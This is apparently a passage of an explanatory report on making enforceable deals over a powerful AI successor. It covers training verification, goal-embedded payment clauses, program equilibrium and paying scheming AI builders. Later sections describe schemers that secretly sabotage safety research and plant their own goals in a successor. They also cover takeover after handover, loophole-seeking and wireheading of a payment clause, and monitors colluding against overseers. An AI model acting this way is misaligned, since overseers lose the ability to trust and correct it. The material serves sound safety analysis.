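Another approach, which takes less computation, is to keep records of the training and check some of them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the builder saves copies of the weights at intervals and hands them over with the training data and code. The inspector reruns parts of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. The inspector can also test for missing or invented data, because a model does unusually well on examples it has recently seen. These tests don't provide the mathematical certainty of a cryptographic proof.

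The less of the training the builder falsified, the more of it the inspector has to rerun to catch the cheating. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the inspector reruns 100 at random. If the builder cheated in ten segments, the inspector has about a 65% chance of rerunning at least one of them. If it cheated in only one, the chance is 10%, and to raise that to 75% the inspector would have to rerun 750 segments.

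Even a perfect proof of training does not establish which goals the successor has. It shows only that the builder followed a particular training procedure, and many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. The builder could also choose data that would teach the successor to favour the builder, and the proof would still be valid because the builder did use that data.

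The proof is more useful when combined with an audit. The three successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues had the real training data. A cheating builder would give the payer's inspectors a cleaned-up version of the data, but a proof of training would expose the substitution. The parties should also jointly generate the random numbers used in training, since a builder that chose them alone could influence the result in ways the data doesn't show.

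### What access should the payer demand?

The payer's inspectors need to be present from the beginning. They should help choose the hardware, design and training data, because it may be impossible to find out later what the builder did with them. They also need an account of all the builder's computing power, to reduce the chance that the builder creates a second successor elsewhere.

The inspectors should examine the successor at regular intervals during training and keep copies of the earlier versions. An early version is less capable, so it is less likely to understand that it is being tested or to hide its goals well. If the successor's apparent goals change suddenly between two copies, the inspectors know which part of training to investigate.

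The inspectors need the finished successor's weights, its real training data, and permission to run copies in isolation and retrain them experimentally. They also need time. The auditing teams had three days, but they were looking for one objective in a model that had no plan to resist them. The contract should let the inspectors decide when they have finished, and the successor should stay isolated until then.

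An honest builder has a reason to object to this, because a payer with its own copy of the weights can run the successor without paying. The inspection therefore has to take place in a building that neither party controls alone, with both watching the data that leaves. Limiting the rate of that data would help. At a million bits a second, a trillion weights of two bytes each would take about six months to leave, while the inspectors' written reports would take moments.

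The builder may still dislike having inspectors in its building for months, but giving them access can raise the price it gets. If the payer must pay first and is only 60% confident that the successor will serve it, no price suits both parties. If full access would raise the payer's confidence in an honest builder to 90%, the payer would pay up to 90 units. An honest builder should then be willing to accept up to 30 units' worth of cost and inconvenience from the inspection.

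## Can the AI itself be built to keep the deal?

Inspection can confirm that the payer is getting the right successor, but it can't make the payer pay. After the handover, no court or holder can force payment either, because the successor is stronger than all of them. The parties could instead give the successor itself the goal of paying the builder.

### A payment clause

A payment clause is a part of the successor's goals that makes it hand the builder 80 units of its output before it starts serving the payer. The payer keeps the other 20. The payer cannot default, because it makes no decision after delivery, and it needs no wealth today.

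The builder must be confident that the successor will honour the clause. If the chance of this is s, the builder expects 80s units from building for the payer and 60 from building for itself, so s must be at least 75%. The builder would need the same confidence to rely on the payer's promise, but it could only guess what the payer would do later. It can judge the successor better, because it designs the successor and can examine it before switching it on.

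The clause could be a penalty for not paying the builder. Suppose the successor scores each outcome by the number of units the payer has, minus the penalty if it hasn't paid. It gives paying a score of 20 and not paying a score of 100 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 80 is enough to make it pay. The successor always knows whether it has paid, whereas a court that misses some breaches has to threaten a much larger penalty. The clause also works whichever decision theory the successor follows.

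A payer with no wealth must still contribute something to the deal. If the builder could earn the same 100 units alone, it would build the AI for itself and keep them all. The example makes sense if, for instance, the payer has the exclusive right to mine certain minerals that nobody can extract without a very powerful AI.

The clause also reduces the payer's risk. If the builder openly builds for itself, it gets its usual 60 units and the payer pays nothing. The builder can gain more only by delivering an AI that pretends to serve the payer, uses the mining rights and gives the builder all 100 units. Suppose an inspector catches this with probability q, and a builder that is caught goes back to building for itself. Cheating is then worth 100 − 40q units on average, compared with 80 for honesty if the clause is certain to hold. An inspector that never rejects honest work therefore needs to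 catch only half of the cheats to remove the average gain from cheating.

If the successor's output is uncertain, the builder may prefer a share of it to a fixed amount. Suppose the successor is equally likely to produce 50 units or 150. With a clause for 80 units, the builder would get 50 or 80, an average of 65. With a clause for 80% of the output, it would get 40 or 120, an average of 80.

### Giving the successor both parties' goals

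In the story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that wants only paperclips expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. As a result, it doesn't want to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes strong enough to do so.

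A builder could ask for similar protection. The successor would maximise

w × (the builder's utility) + (1 − w) × (the payer's utility),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight plays the part of a price, but its effect depends on the shape of the two utility functions. The table shows how many of the 100 units the builder would get if both parties had the same kind of utility function.

| Builder's weight | Utility proportional to units | Square root of units | Logarithm of units |
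|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any amount | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 69 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 84 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Both parties gain if the builder gets more than 60 units but fewer than 100. With logarithmic utility, any weight on the builder's utility between 0.6 and 1 achieves this, and a weight of 0.8 gives the same result as a price of 80. With square-root utility, the range starts at about 0.55. If utility is proportional to units, no weight reliably works, because the successor is indifferent between all divisions at 0.5 and gives everything to one party at any other weight.

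In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) notes this difficulty and suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that the chosen weights lead to a single best outcome. He also points out that a Pareto optimal outcome can still be unacceptable. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other, and a successor that ignores the payer completely meets that definition. The parties therefore have to compare what each weight would give them with what they would get without a deal.

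They must also fix the scale on which the successor measures each party's utility. If the builder doubled all its utility numbers, its preferences would stay the same, but a weight of 0.8 would bring it 89 units instead of 80. Critch warns that parties may exaggerate how much the machine's decisions matter to them, or how well they could do alone.

A deal with a payment clause is still a purchase, because the builder has a limited claim, and once the successor has met it, the successor follows only the payer's goals. Even a permanent share of the output would be a purchase, much like a royalty, as long as the builder's goals had no influence on how the successor used the rest. If the successor instead weighs both parties' goals, the builder's interests count in every decision it makes, including in situations nobody foresaw, so the parties own the successor jointly. This protects the builder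 better, since the successor still cares how the builder fares after paying it. But the payer no longer gets an AI that serves only the payer, and should expect to give up less in return.

### When the parties expect different things

Critch studies two parties that build one machine to act for both. They might be countries sharing a powerful AI or a couple buying a household robot. He shows that if they disagree about how the world works, a machine that gives each party's goals a fixed weight will miss deals that both would want.

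In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the opposite. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects a utility of 27 (90% of 30), which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing.

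A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. Whatever the colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, splits the cake if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine observes. Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5, but Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to the robot seeing red, and Bob gave 0.1. If the robot sees red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, so Alice gets the cake. In effect, the machine settles a bet between them at every step. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, a result the economist John Harsanyi had obtained earlier.

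Suppose that both parties have logarithmic utility and that the successor initially gives the builder a weight of 0.8. The payer thinks there is a 90% chance that the successor will find a rich mineral deposit, and the builder thinks the chance is 50%.

| | Builder | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights never change | 80 | 20 |
| The successor finds the deposit | 69 | 31 |
| The successor finds no deposit | 95 | 5 |

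Both parties prefer the shifting weights. For simplicity, the successor has 100 units to divide in either case. Based on their own beliefs, the builder expects to get 82 units on average and the payer expects 28. The total exceeds 100 because they disagree about the odds.

The adjustments can add up to a large change. If the parties disagreed in this way about ten separate events and the payer's favoured outcome occurred every time, the builder would end up with about 1% of the resources. The builder would initially have given this a one-in-a-thousand chance. A builder that thought its predictions might be systematically wrong would have good reason to want a guaranteed minimum.

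Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. He considers this unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. The less informed party might then give up some of its weight in exchange for that evidence. A builder probably knows more than the payer about how the successor will perform, so a payer that agreed to shifting weights without seeing the builder's evidence would be betting against an expert.

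### Merging without going first

Weighted goals don't settle who hands over what, or when. In 2009, Dai proposed an answer for two AI systems that want to merge. Both would monitor the construction of a joint machine, as in Freeman's proposal, then hand over their resources to it and shut down.

Whichever AI transfers its resources first seems to risk losing everything. Dai's solution was to program the joint machine so that, if only one AI transfers, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both transfer.

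In the worked example, the builder would contribute the computing power to run the successor, and the payer would contribute its mining rights. If both transfer what they promised, the successor produces 100 units and gives the builder 80. If only the builder transfers, the successor works for the builder and produces 60. The payer gets nothing without the builder's computing power, even if the payer has transferred its rights.

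| | Payer transfers | Payer does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder transfers | Builder 80, payer 20 | Builder 60, payer 0 |
| Builder does not transfer | Builder 60, payer 0 | Builder 60, payer 0 |

Neither party ever does worse by transferring, and each does 20 units better if the other transfers too. They need no court, and it doesn't matter who goes first.

The program has to recognise when a transfer is complete. Suppose the payer hands over half of its mining rights and then hesitates. If the machine treated this as a failure and went to work for the builder with those rights, the builder would have a reason to obstruct the rest of the transfer. The program should therefore return partial contributions. Some assets, such as a government licence issued to one named company, are hard to transfer. The parties must also be willing to let the joint machine act in their place. A party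 that stayed active and secretly kept some of its resources could still compete with the machine.

### Programs that read each other

Dai conjectured that two AI systems that can merge securely can make the same agreements as two that can read each other's code. Game theorists have studied the code-reading case for decades.

If the builder and the payer must act at the same time, and neither can see what the other has done, their results are the same as in the earlier sections.

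| | Payer pays 80 | Payer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Builder builds for the payer | Builder 80, payer 20 | Builder 0, payer 100 |
| Builder builds for itself | Builder 140, payer −80 | Builder 60, payer 0 |

Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 60 and 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves both players worse off.

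*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a computer program that acts for it and can read the other player's program as a file. Suppose the payer and the builder both submit the same program, which keeps the deal if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If the builder submits anything else, the payer's program doesn't pay, and the builder gets at most 60. If the payer submits anything else, it gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

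The arrangement is very fragile, as Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, explained to Filan in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but both defect because their text isn't identical. An extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would have the same result.

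*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The other program doesn't have to be an exact copy of FairBot. Two FairBots will cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even though each one's decision depends on a proof about the other. The same theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that relies on proof.

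Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would show each FairBot that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate too. So if P is provable, P is true, and the programs can prove this from the code. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the rules of proof are sound.

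FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. A payer using it would give 80 units to a builder whose program builds for the payer unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A payer using PrudentBot keeps the 80 units when dealing with the unconditional builder, but PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

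*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a simpler program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a probability of 1%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, and they stop after about 100 levels on average. If the payer used this program, a builder that always cheated would average 60.8 units instead of 80. If the builder used it, a payer that always defaulted would average 1 unit instead of 20. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer favour programs of this kind partly because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same.

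### Can real AI systems do this?

Oesterheld questions how many real programs anyone can prove things about. He and Filan see the proofs partly as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about what another agent will do. Recent experiments test whether language models can form such beliefs by reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and revealing names removed, and 84% of the time with every name replaced by a random string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

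If an inspector missed 12% of cheats and rejected 12% of honest work, its errors would total 24%, just within the limit for escrow in the worked example. Later models may well be more accurate. But these programs were short, their programmers had no reason to hide what the code did, and predicting ten moves is far easier than predicting what a successor will do after the handover.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs, read each other's, and revise their own over ten rounds. Some models had instructions to deceive their opponents where it helped, and they wrote feints into their code. This didn't help them do much better than their opponents, so reading each other's programs gave some protection against deception in these games.

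A neural network has no readable program of this kind, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's policy. This makes the idea more practical, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a proof.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examine what happens when each program has only partial information about the other. They worry that AI systems meant to monitor one another might cooperate against their human overseers. They used the proof checker Lean to confirm their results on programs that search for proofs of limited length. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Cooperation also spread further in a simulated population where successful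 programs became more common.

The deal over the successor can hold even with partial information. If neither program ever raises a false alarm, the payer's program must detect at least 75% of cheating builders, and the builder's program must detect at least 80% of defaulting payers.

All these results assume that the program each party shows is the one that acts, and that neither party can replace its program after reading the other's. A payer that will receive a powerful successor can't guarantee this, because the successor might overrule the payer's program as soon as the builder delivers it. The conditional promise therefore has to be part of the successor.

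### Commitment devices outside the successor

Forethought suggests that states could bind themselves by handing some decisions to AI systems. One such AI might retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to launch a nuclear counterattack after an enemy strike, though an AI could be much less crude and match its response to the size of the breach. A different AI might damage the state that installed it if that state broke the agreement.

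To deter default in the worked example, the payer's device would have to destroy more than 80 of the 100 units the payer gets from the successor. A device that destroyed all 100 would have to work more than 80% of the time. Forethought also warns that these devices only leave the verification problem "one layer removed", because each side still has to check what the other side's device will do. In a purchase, the successor works for the payer, so it has a reason to dismantle the device before the device can act.

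The parties could commit gradually while they still have equal power. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. The payer might first give up its ability to edit the successor's goals, and the builder might then give up its own. Such a sequence doesn't always exist, and checking whether one does can require an enormous amount of computation.

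Forethought also considers partial mergers. The members of the European Union centralised their trade policy and competition rules, and many also adopted a common currency, partly to become too dependent on one another to fight. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Peter Salib that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together. The successor would then itself be the enforcer, so neither power would have to build a second machine strong enough to control it.

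### Will the clause last?

An AI normally protects its goals from change, so it will protect a payment clause that is one of those goals. But if the builder adds the clause as an outside restriction on an AI that otherwise wants only what the payer wants, the AI won't protect it, because removing it would gain the payer 80 units.

Accidents could also destroy the clause when the successor rewrites itself. If each rewrite carries a 1% risk, the clause has a 75% chance of surviving 28 rewrites, so the successor should pay before the 29th. But the builder also needs the successor to leave the payment alone afterwards, so that part of the clause must last as long as the builder wants to keep the money.

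The payment clause must cover any AI the successor builds. Otherwise the successor could transfer all its resources to a new AI that has the payer's goals but no payment clause, just as a firm might escape the Windfall Clause by selling its technology to a company that never signed. Whether the successor would look for such a loophole depends on its exact goals.

Suppose the successor wants to satisfy the wording of the clause as cheaply as possible and then serve the payer. It could pay in a currency it was about to make worthless, pay a company that had the builder's name but obeyed the successor, or hand over 80 units and then charge the builder 80 for electricity. Each of these tricks would be worth up to 80 units to the payer, and a very intelligent successor would probably think of many more than the builder could rule out.

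Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem called wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the internal record of its success instead of achieving what the record was meant to measure. They argue that such an AI's real goal was the record all along. If the builder's clause refers to an entry in a ledger, the successor can satisfy it by editing the ledger.

A broader clause would leave fewer loopholes. For example, the successor's goal might be that the builder really ends up with 80 units' worth of what the builder values. The successor would then need to know the builder's utility function, as it would with weighted goals. The payer also has to make sure the clause has a limit, because a builder that must be paid until it is satisfied might never be satisfied.

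### Who gets the gains?

Even if the makers can build a successor that reliably keeps their agreement, they still have to decide what to agree on. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the worked example, that minimum is 60 units for the builder and 0 for the payer, so every price from 60 to 100 is possible. Oesterheld describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player accepts this because the other's program would otherwise always defect.

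The ability to make binding commitments can even prevent a deal. Suppose the builder submits a program that accepts only prices of 90 or more, and the payer submits one that accepts only prices of 70 or less. Both programs work as intended, but the parties lose the 40 units they could have shared. If the builder could commit to its program first and show it to the payer, it could demand 99 units, and the payer would do best to accept. For the same reason, the payer would want to go first and offer 61. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before reading the other's program.

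The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a rule for dividing the gains before they write any programs. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. At a price P, the product is (P − 60) × (100 − P), which is largest when P is 80. But the rule relies on what the parties report about their alternatives. If the builder convinced the payer that its own successor would be worth 80 units instead of 60, the rule would set the price at 90.

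## What changes when humans pay an AI to build its successor?

The builder may be an AI. Developers already use AI systems to help make the next ones, and a system may acquire goals its developers did not intend. It would then prefer a successor that shared those goals. The developers could pay it to help build one that serves human goals instead.

AI companies report that their systems already do much of the work of AI development. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) adds that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would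 take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither company claims that its AI chooses the next system's goals. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that people still decide what OpenAI's agents work on. But an AI that writes most of the code, faster than reviewers can check it, has many opportunities to influence its successor.

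### How the positions change

At first the humans are much stronger than an AI builder. They can retrain it, shut it down, or erase its memory of a negotiation and start again with a fresh copy, using whatever the first one revealed. The AI can't sue them, because the law does not treat it as a person that can own property or make contracts. So unlike a human builder, who can enforce payment until the handover, an AI builder can't enforce it at any stage. Once the humans have the successor, they have the usual reason to default, since they already have what they agreed to pay for.

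If the AI has secretly given its own goals to the successor, the advantage passes from the humans to the AI at the handover. The humans can no longer retrain or shut down anything that matters. They can still withhold the payment, but the AI doesn't need it.

### Which AI builders can humans pay?

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes when a deal is plausible. A schemer is an AI that hides its unintended goals and acts strategically to advance them. In the essay's example, a schemer does a company's software engineering in March 2028. It is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research where nobody can check the results. In December the company deploys a more capable AI, which also has unintended goals, and AI systems eventually take over. The first AI may gain nothing from the takeover,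 because the later ones may have quite different goals.

Redwood Research would offer the first AI compensation for helping to make later systems safe. It could stop sabotaging the research and training data that go into the next model, for example, or reveal security holes it knows about. The essay expects deals to be most useful with an AI that meets five conditions:

- It acts strategically and, without a deal, would keep undermining safety work.
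- It can learn about the deal in a way that makes it keep to it.
- It is unlikely to take over, or to make a successor loyal to itself that could.
- It trusts the humans enough not to demand an unreasonably high price.
- It wants something that humans can provide fairly cheaply and don't find abhorrent.

The third condition matters most here because it determines what the AI gives up. In the worked example, the builder could count on a successor worth 60 units to it. An AI that has to work in secret can't count on one. Suppose the successor might end up serving the humans, the AI builder or neither, with these invented probabilities:

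| | Serves the humans | Serves the AI builder | Serves neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Deal | 70% | 0% | 30% |

A successor that serves the humans is still worth 100 units to them, and one that serves the AI is worth 60 units to it. So the humans gain 20 units on average from the deal, before they pay anything, and the AI loses only 0.6. If the humans pay only when the successor serves them, they can promise up to about 28.6 units, because they expect to pay 70% of the time. The AI would accept that offer if it saw more than a 3% chance that they would keep their word.

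Suppose instead that the AI has a 20% chance of making a loyal successor, and the chance of one that serves neither the AI nor the humans falls to 30%. The AI would be giving up 12 units instead of 0.6, so it would have to be more than 60% sure of being paid to accept the deal. If its chance of making a loyal successor were above about 33%, no payment would suit both sides, even if the AI trusted the humans completely.

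Most of the gain from a deal comes from making it less likely that the successor serves neither the humans nor the AI that builds it. Both want to avoid that outcome, so Redwood Research thinks even an AI that wants as many resources as possible might accept a deal.

The essay calls an AI "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. According to the essay, that chance will probably rise sharply once AI systems can do all AI research and development. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrives on schedule and full automation soon follows, humans may not have long to make deals with AIs that would accept little in return.

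### Why a loyal successor is hard to make

An AI that wants a loyal successor has to solve a problem its developers couldn't, which is how to give an AI the goals they want it to have. It would have to do this in secret and with less feedback, whereas its developers controlled the training. It also might not have had time to work out what it wants. It could instead try to make a successor that obeys it, but Redwood Research thinks this might also be hard to do covertly.

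An AI that only scores its successor's answers during training has less chance to shape the successor's goals than one that carries out the whole training run. The humans can audit the successor for hidden goals, but audits can miss them.

The AI might instead hope that its successor will share its goals by chance. This is almost impossible if the AI cares mainly about what happens to itself, because another AI would care about itself instead. Developers can make a chance match less likely by changing the training data between models.

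A successor with different goals might also reward the AI for having helped it gain power. Redwood Research compares counting on this to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, which has worked out badly for some traitors. The humans have an advantage because they can discuss terms now, whereas the successor can't promise anything until someone builds it.

Some AI systems might accept a deal even if a rebellion were more likely to succeed. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing returns. If such an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, it would still prefer a modest but likely payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion.

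For example, suppose the humans promise 20 units to the AI that has a 20% chance of making a loyal successor. If it values every unit equally, it must be about 86% sure that they will keep their word. If its utility is the square root of its resources, it needs to be only about 49% sure. The developers would have to teach the AI this attitude to risk despite having failed to teach it the right goals.

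### Which AI has agreed?

A company may run thousands of copies of its AI at once, and the copy that accepts the deal may not be the one that writes the successor's training code. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether an agreement with one copy would bind the others. The company could put a summary of the deal at the start of every later task, but Redwood Research thinks training the AI on documents about the deal would probably work better.

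An AI may also agree to a deal when it has nothing to offer in return. It might never have sabotaged anything, or it might scheme only in certain situations and forget the deal when they arise. Humans could try to avoid this by paying only AI systems that were scheming and could help, but that would reward a builder for sabotaging the successor, since one that would have served the humans anyway would get nothing. Transformer describes a hypothetical company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of an AI's past scheming. The AI might conclude that it should scheme more and save the evidence.

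The value of a deal is roughly the product of how much the two sides can gain, how likely the AI is to do its part, and how likely the humans are to do theirs. A generous offer can make up for some distrust, but no offer is large enough if one side is certain the other will cheat.

### Paying once the humans can judge the work

Humans may not be able to tell at the time whether an AI is doing its best on the successor. Suppose they think it is only 50% likely to keep the deal. If they must pay whenever the successor serves them, whether or not the AI helped, the most they can promise falls from 28.6 units to 16.7. If they can wait until they know what the AI did, they can still promise 28.6, because they will pay only if it helped.

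Redwood Research suggests this kind of delay. The company would set money aside for the AI and keep most of it invested in escrow until the world had become stable. By then people should have more powerful AI systems that they can trust, and better tools for examining the early AI's motives. They could use these to find out whether it had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. For this, the company would have to preserve the AI's weights and records of what it did.

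Waiting also gives the AI a stake in the result. Suppose the humans promise 20 units, to be paid only if the successor serves them, and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep their word. Keeping the deal is then worth 7 units to it on average. If it accepts the deal but continues its sabotage, it expects only 5.6 units even if no later investigation would catch it, with 0.6 coming from the small chance of a successor loyal to it and 5 from the payment. It therefore does better by keeping the deal.

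If the AI thinks it has only a 10% chance of being paid, keeping the deal is worth 1.4 units and cheating is worth 1.6. An investigation that catches slightly more than 20% of cheats would make honesty the better choice. But an AI with a 20% chance of making a loyal successor would turn down both offers, since that chance is worth 12 units.

Delayed payment works badly with an AI that cares mostly about the near future. If each year of waiting makes a payment worth 10% less to it, the 7 units paid ten years from now are worth about 2.4, still more than the 0.6 units it could expect without a deal. If the yearly loss is 30%, they are worth only 0.2. Humans could pay such an AI immediately for help they can check immediately, such as pointing out a flaw it had hidden in the successor's code.

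The company must also be able to deliver what it promises. It can offer money, shares or computing time, but it has no authority to give away part of humanity's future resources. An AI that wants some of those resources might need a promise from governments as well.

### Human trustees

An AI can't make a contract, but someone else could make one on its behalf. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with law professor Gabriel Weil. The company signs separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to publicly recommend that the AI work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay them if the AI does the work safely and would spend the money acceptably.

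The trustees have to make the public recommendation because a contract generally requires each side to owe the other something. If the company then refused to pay them, they could sue it as any other person could.

Each trustee also promises the AI to spend the money, including anything won in court, as the AI asks. No court would enforce this promise, because the AI still can't sue. The scheme therefore provides a legal way to hold the company to its promise, but the AI must still rely on the trustees to keep their word. Nardo thinks an AI might nevertheless find it easier to trust particular people than to trust courts to side with a machine against humans.

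Using several trustees spreads the risk. If the AI divides the payment equally among ten people who are each 80% likely to keep their word, it still expects to get 80% of the money. But the chance that it gets nothing falls from 20% to about one in ten million if the trustees decide independently. Nardo suggests choosing people from different countries for a similar reason, although this wouldn't help if the company went bankrupt.

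One commenter on the proposal suggested leaving the money with an escrow agent, so that the trustees would decide only whether the AI had earned it and could not keep it themselves. Another warned that an AI takeover could happen before a court settled any dispute. A third thought the approach dangerous because an AI could more easily manipulate prominent people who felt they owed it something.

Redwood Research proposes a foundation instead, with a board of trustees who represent the interests of AI systems that make deals. The company would donate to the foundation and earmark the money for a particular AI. The law isn't designed for such an arrangement, so the founders would have to choose trustees who cared about keeping promises to AIs. If the foundation existed early enough, later models would also learn about it from their training data.

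The law professor Peter Salib would close the gap more directly, by giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. He argues that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals can pursue them only by uncooperative means. An article in Transformer compares these rights to those of corporations, which have them without being conscious. Nardo doubts that legal rights for AI systems are desirable, or that they could be established and tested in court soon enough.

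All these arrangements depend on courts still having power when the payment is due. A successor that serves humanity broadly might uphold the arrangements, but one that serves only the company might let the company ignore them.

### Should an AI believe any offer?

A sound contract is useless if the AI thinks it is fake. The forum post *strategy stealing argument against ai dealmaking* (November 2025) argues that an AI should expect such offers to be fake. In its example, a company considers offering its AI shares, to be handed over if a panel of judges decides ten years later that the AI did its work properly. One employee asks why the company should really hand over the shares, since it controls everything the AI sees and could show it forged legal documents and train it on invented stories of promises kept.

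The argument has four premises:

1. For every honest offer, there is a deceptive one that the AI can't tell apart from it.
2. The AI will therefore behave the same way in response to either.
3. The deceptive offer costs less.
4. If two offers produce the same behaviour, the company should choose the cheaper one.

So a rational company will never make an honest offer. An AI clever enough to see this won't believe any offer, so deceptive offers won't work either.

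Commenters disputed the first and third premises, arguing that a convincing fake might be impossible or might cost more than keeping the promise. One cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 became suspicious because of the word "the" in an instruction about reading emails. A person who had never set up a real share agreement might not know which details to invent. The AI could also ask to deal through someone whose writing style it knew well. If it noticed a lie, it might say nothing and sabotage the successor.

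A penalty for getting caught makes small promises easier to believe. Suppose forging the documents takes no resources, but the humans lose the deal's 20-unit benefit if the AI detects the forgery. Keeping a promise of 10 units means giving up 7 on average, so honesty is better for them only if the AI would detect a fake more than 35% of the time. Keeping a promise of 2 units means giving up only 1.4 on average, so the chance of detection only has to exceed 7%.

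The fourth premise is only about how this AI behaves in this deal. The company also has a reputation to protect, since other AI systems may later learn whether it kept its promise. But one commenter pointed out that early deals will probably be small and large deals will be rare, so a record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence that the company will keep a large one.

Redwood Research argues that being able to deceive an early AI this thoroughly doesn't make a later one safe. The humans would still need the early AI to do useful work, or some way to stop the later AI without it. If they could only fool the early AI into not rebelling, their skill at deceiving AI systems might make it harder to get help with the successor.

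Researchers have begun to build a record of keeping promises to AI models. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000 as promised. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. The experiment therefore gave little evidence that payment itself motivates a model. The researchers also asked the model to give up much less than control of a successor.

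Developers often deceive AI systems to test them, which makes their real offers harder to believe. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach a special tag only to genuine offers. It could still run deceptive safety tests without the tag, but it would compensate the AI systems it deceived. An AI would have to learn that the tag was reliable, and the company would have to stop anyone else from forging it.
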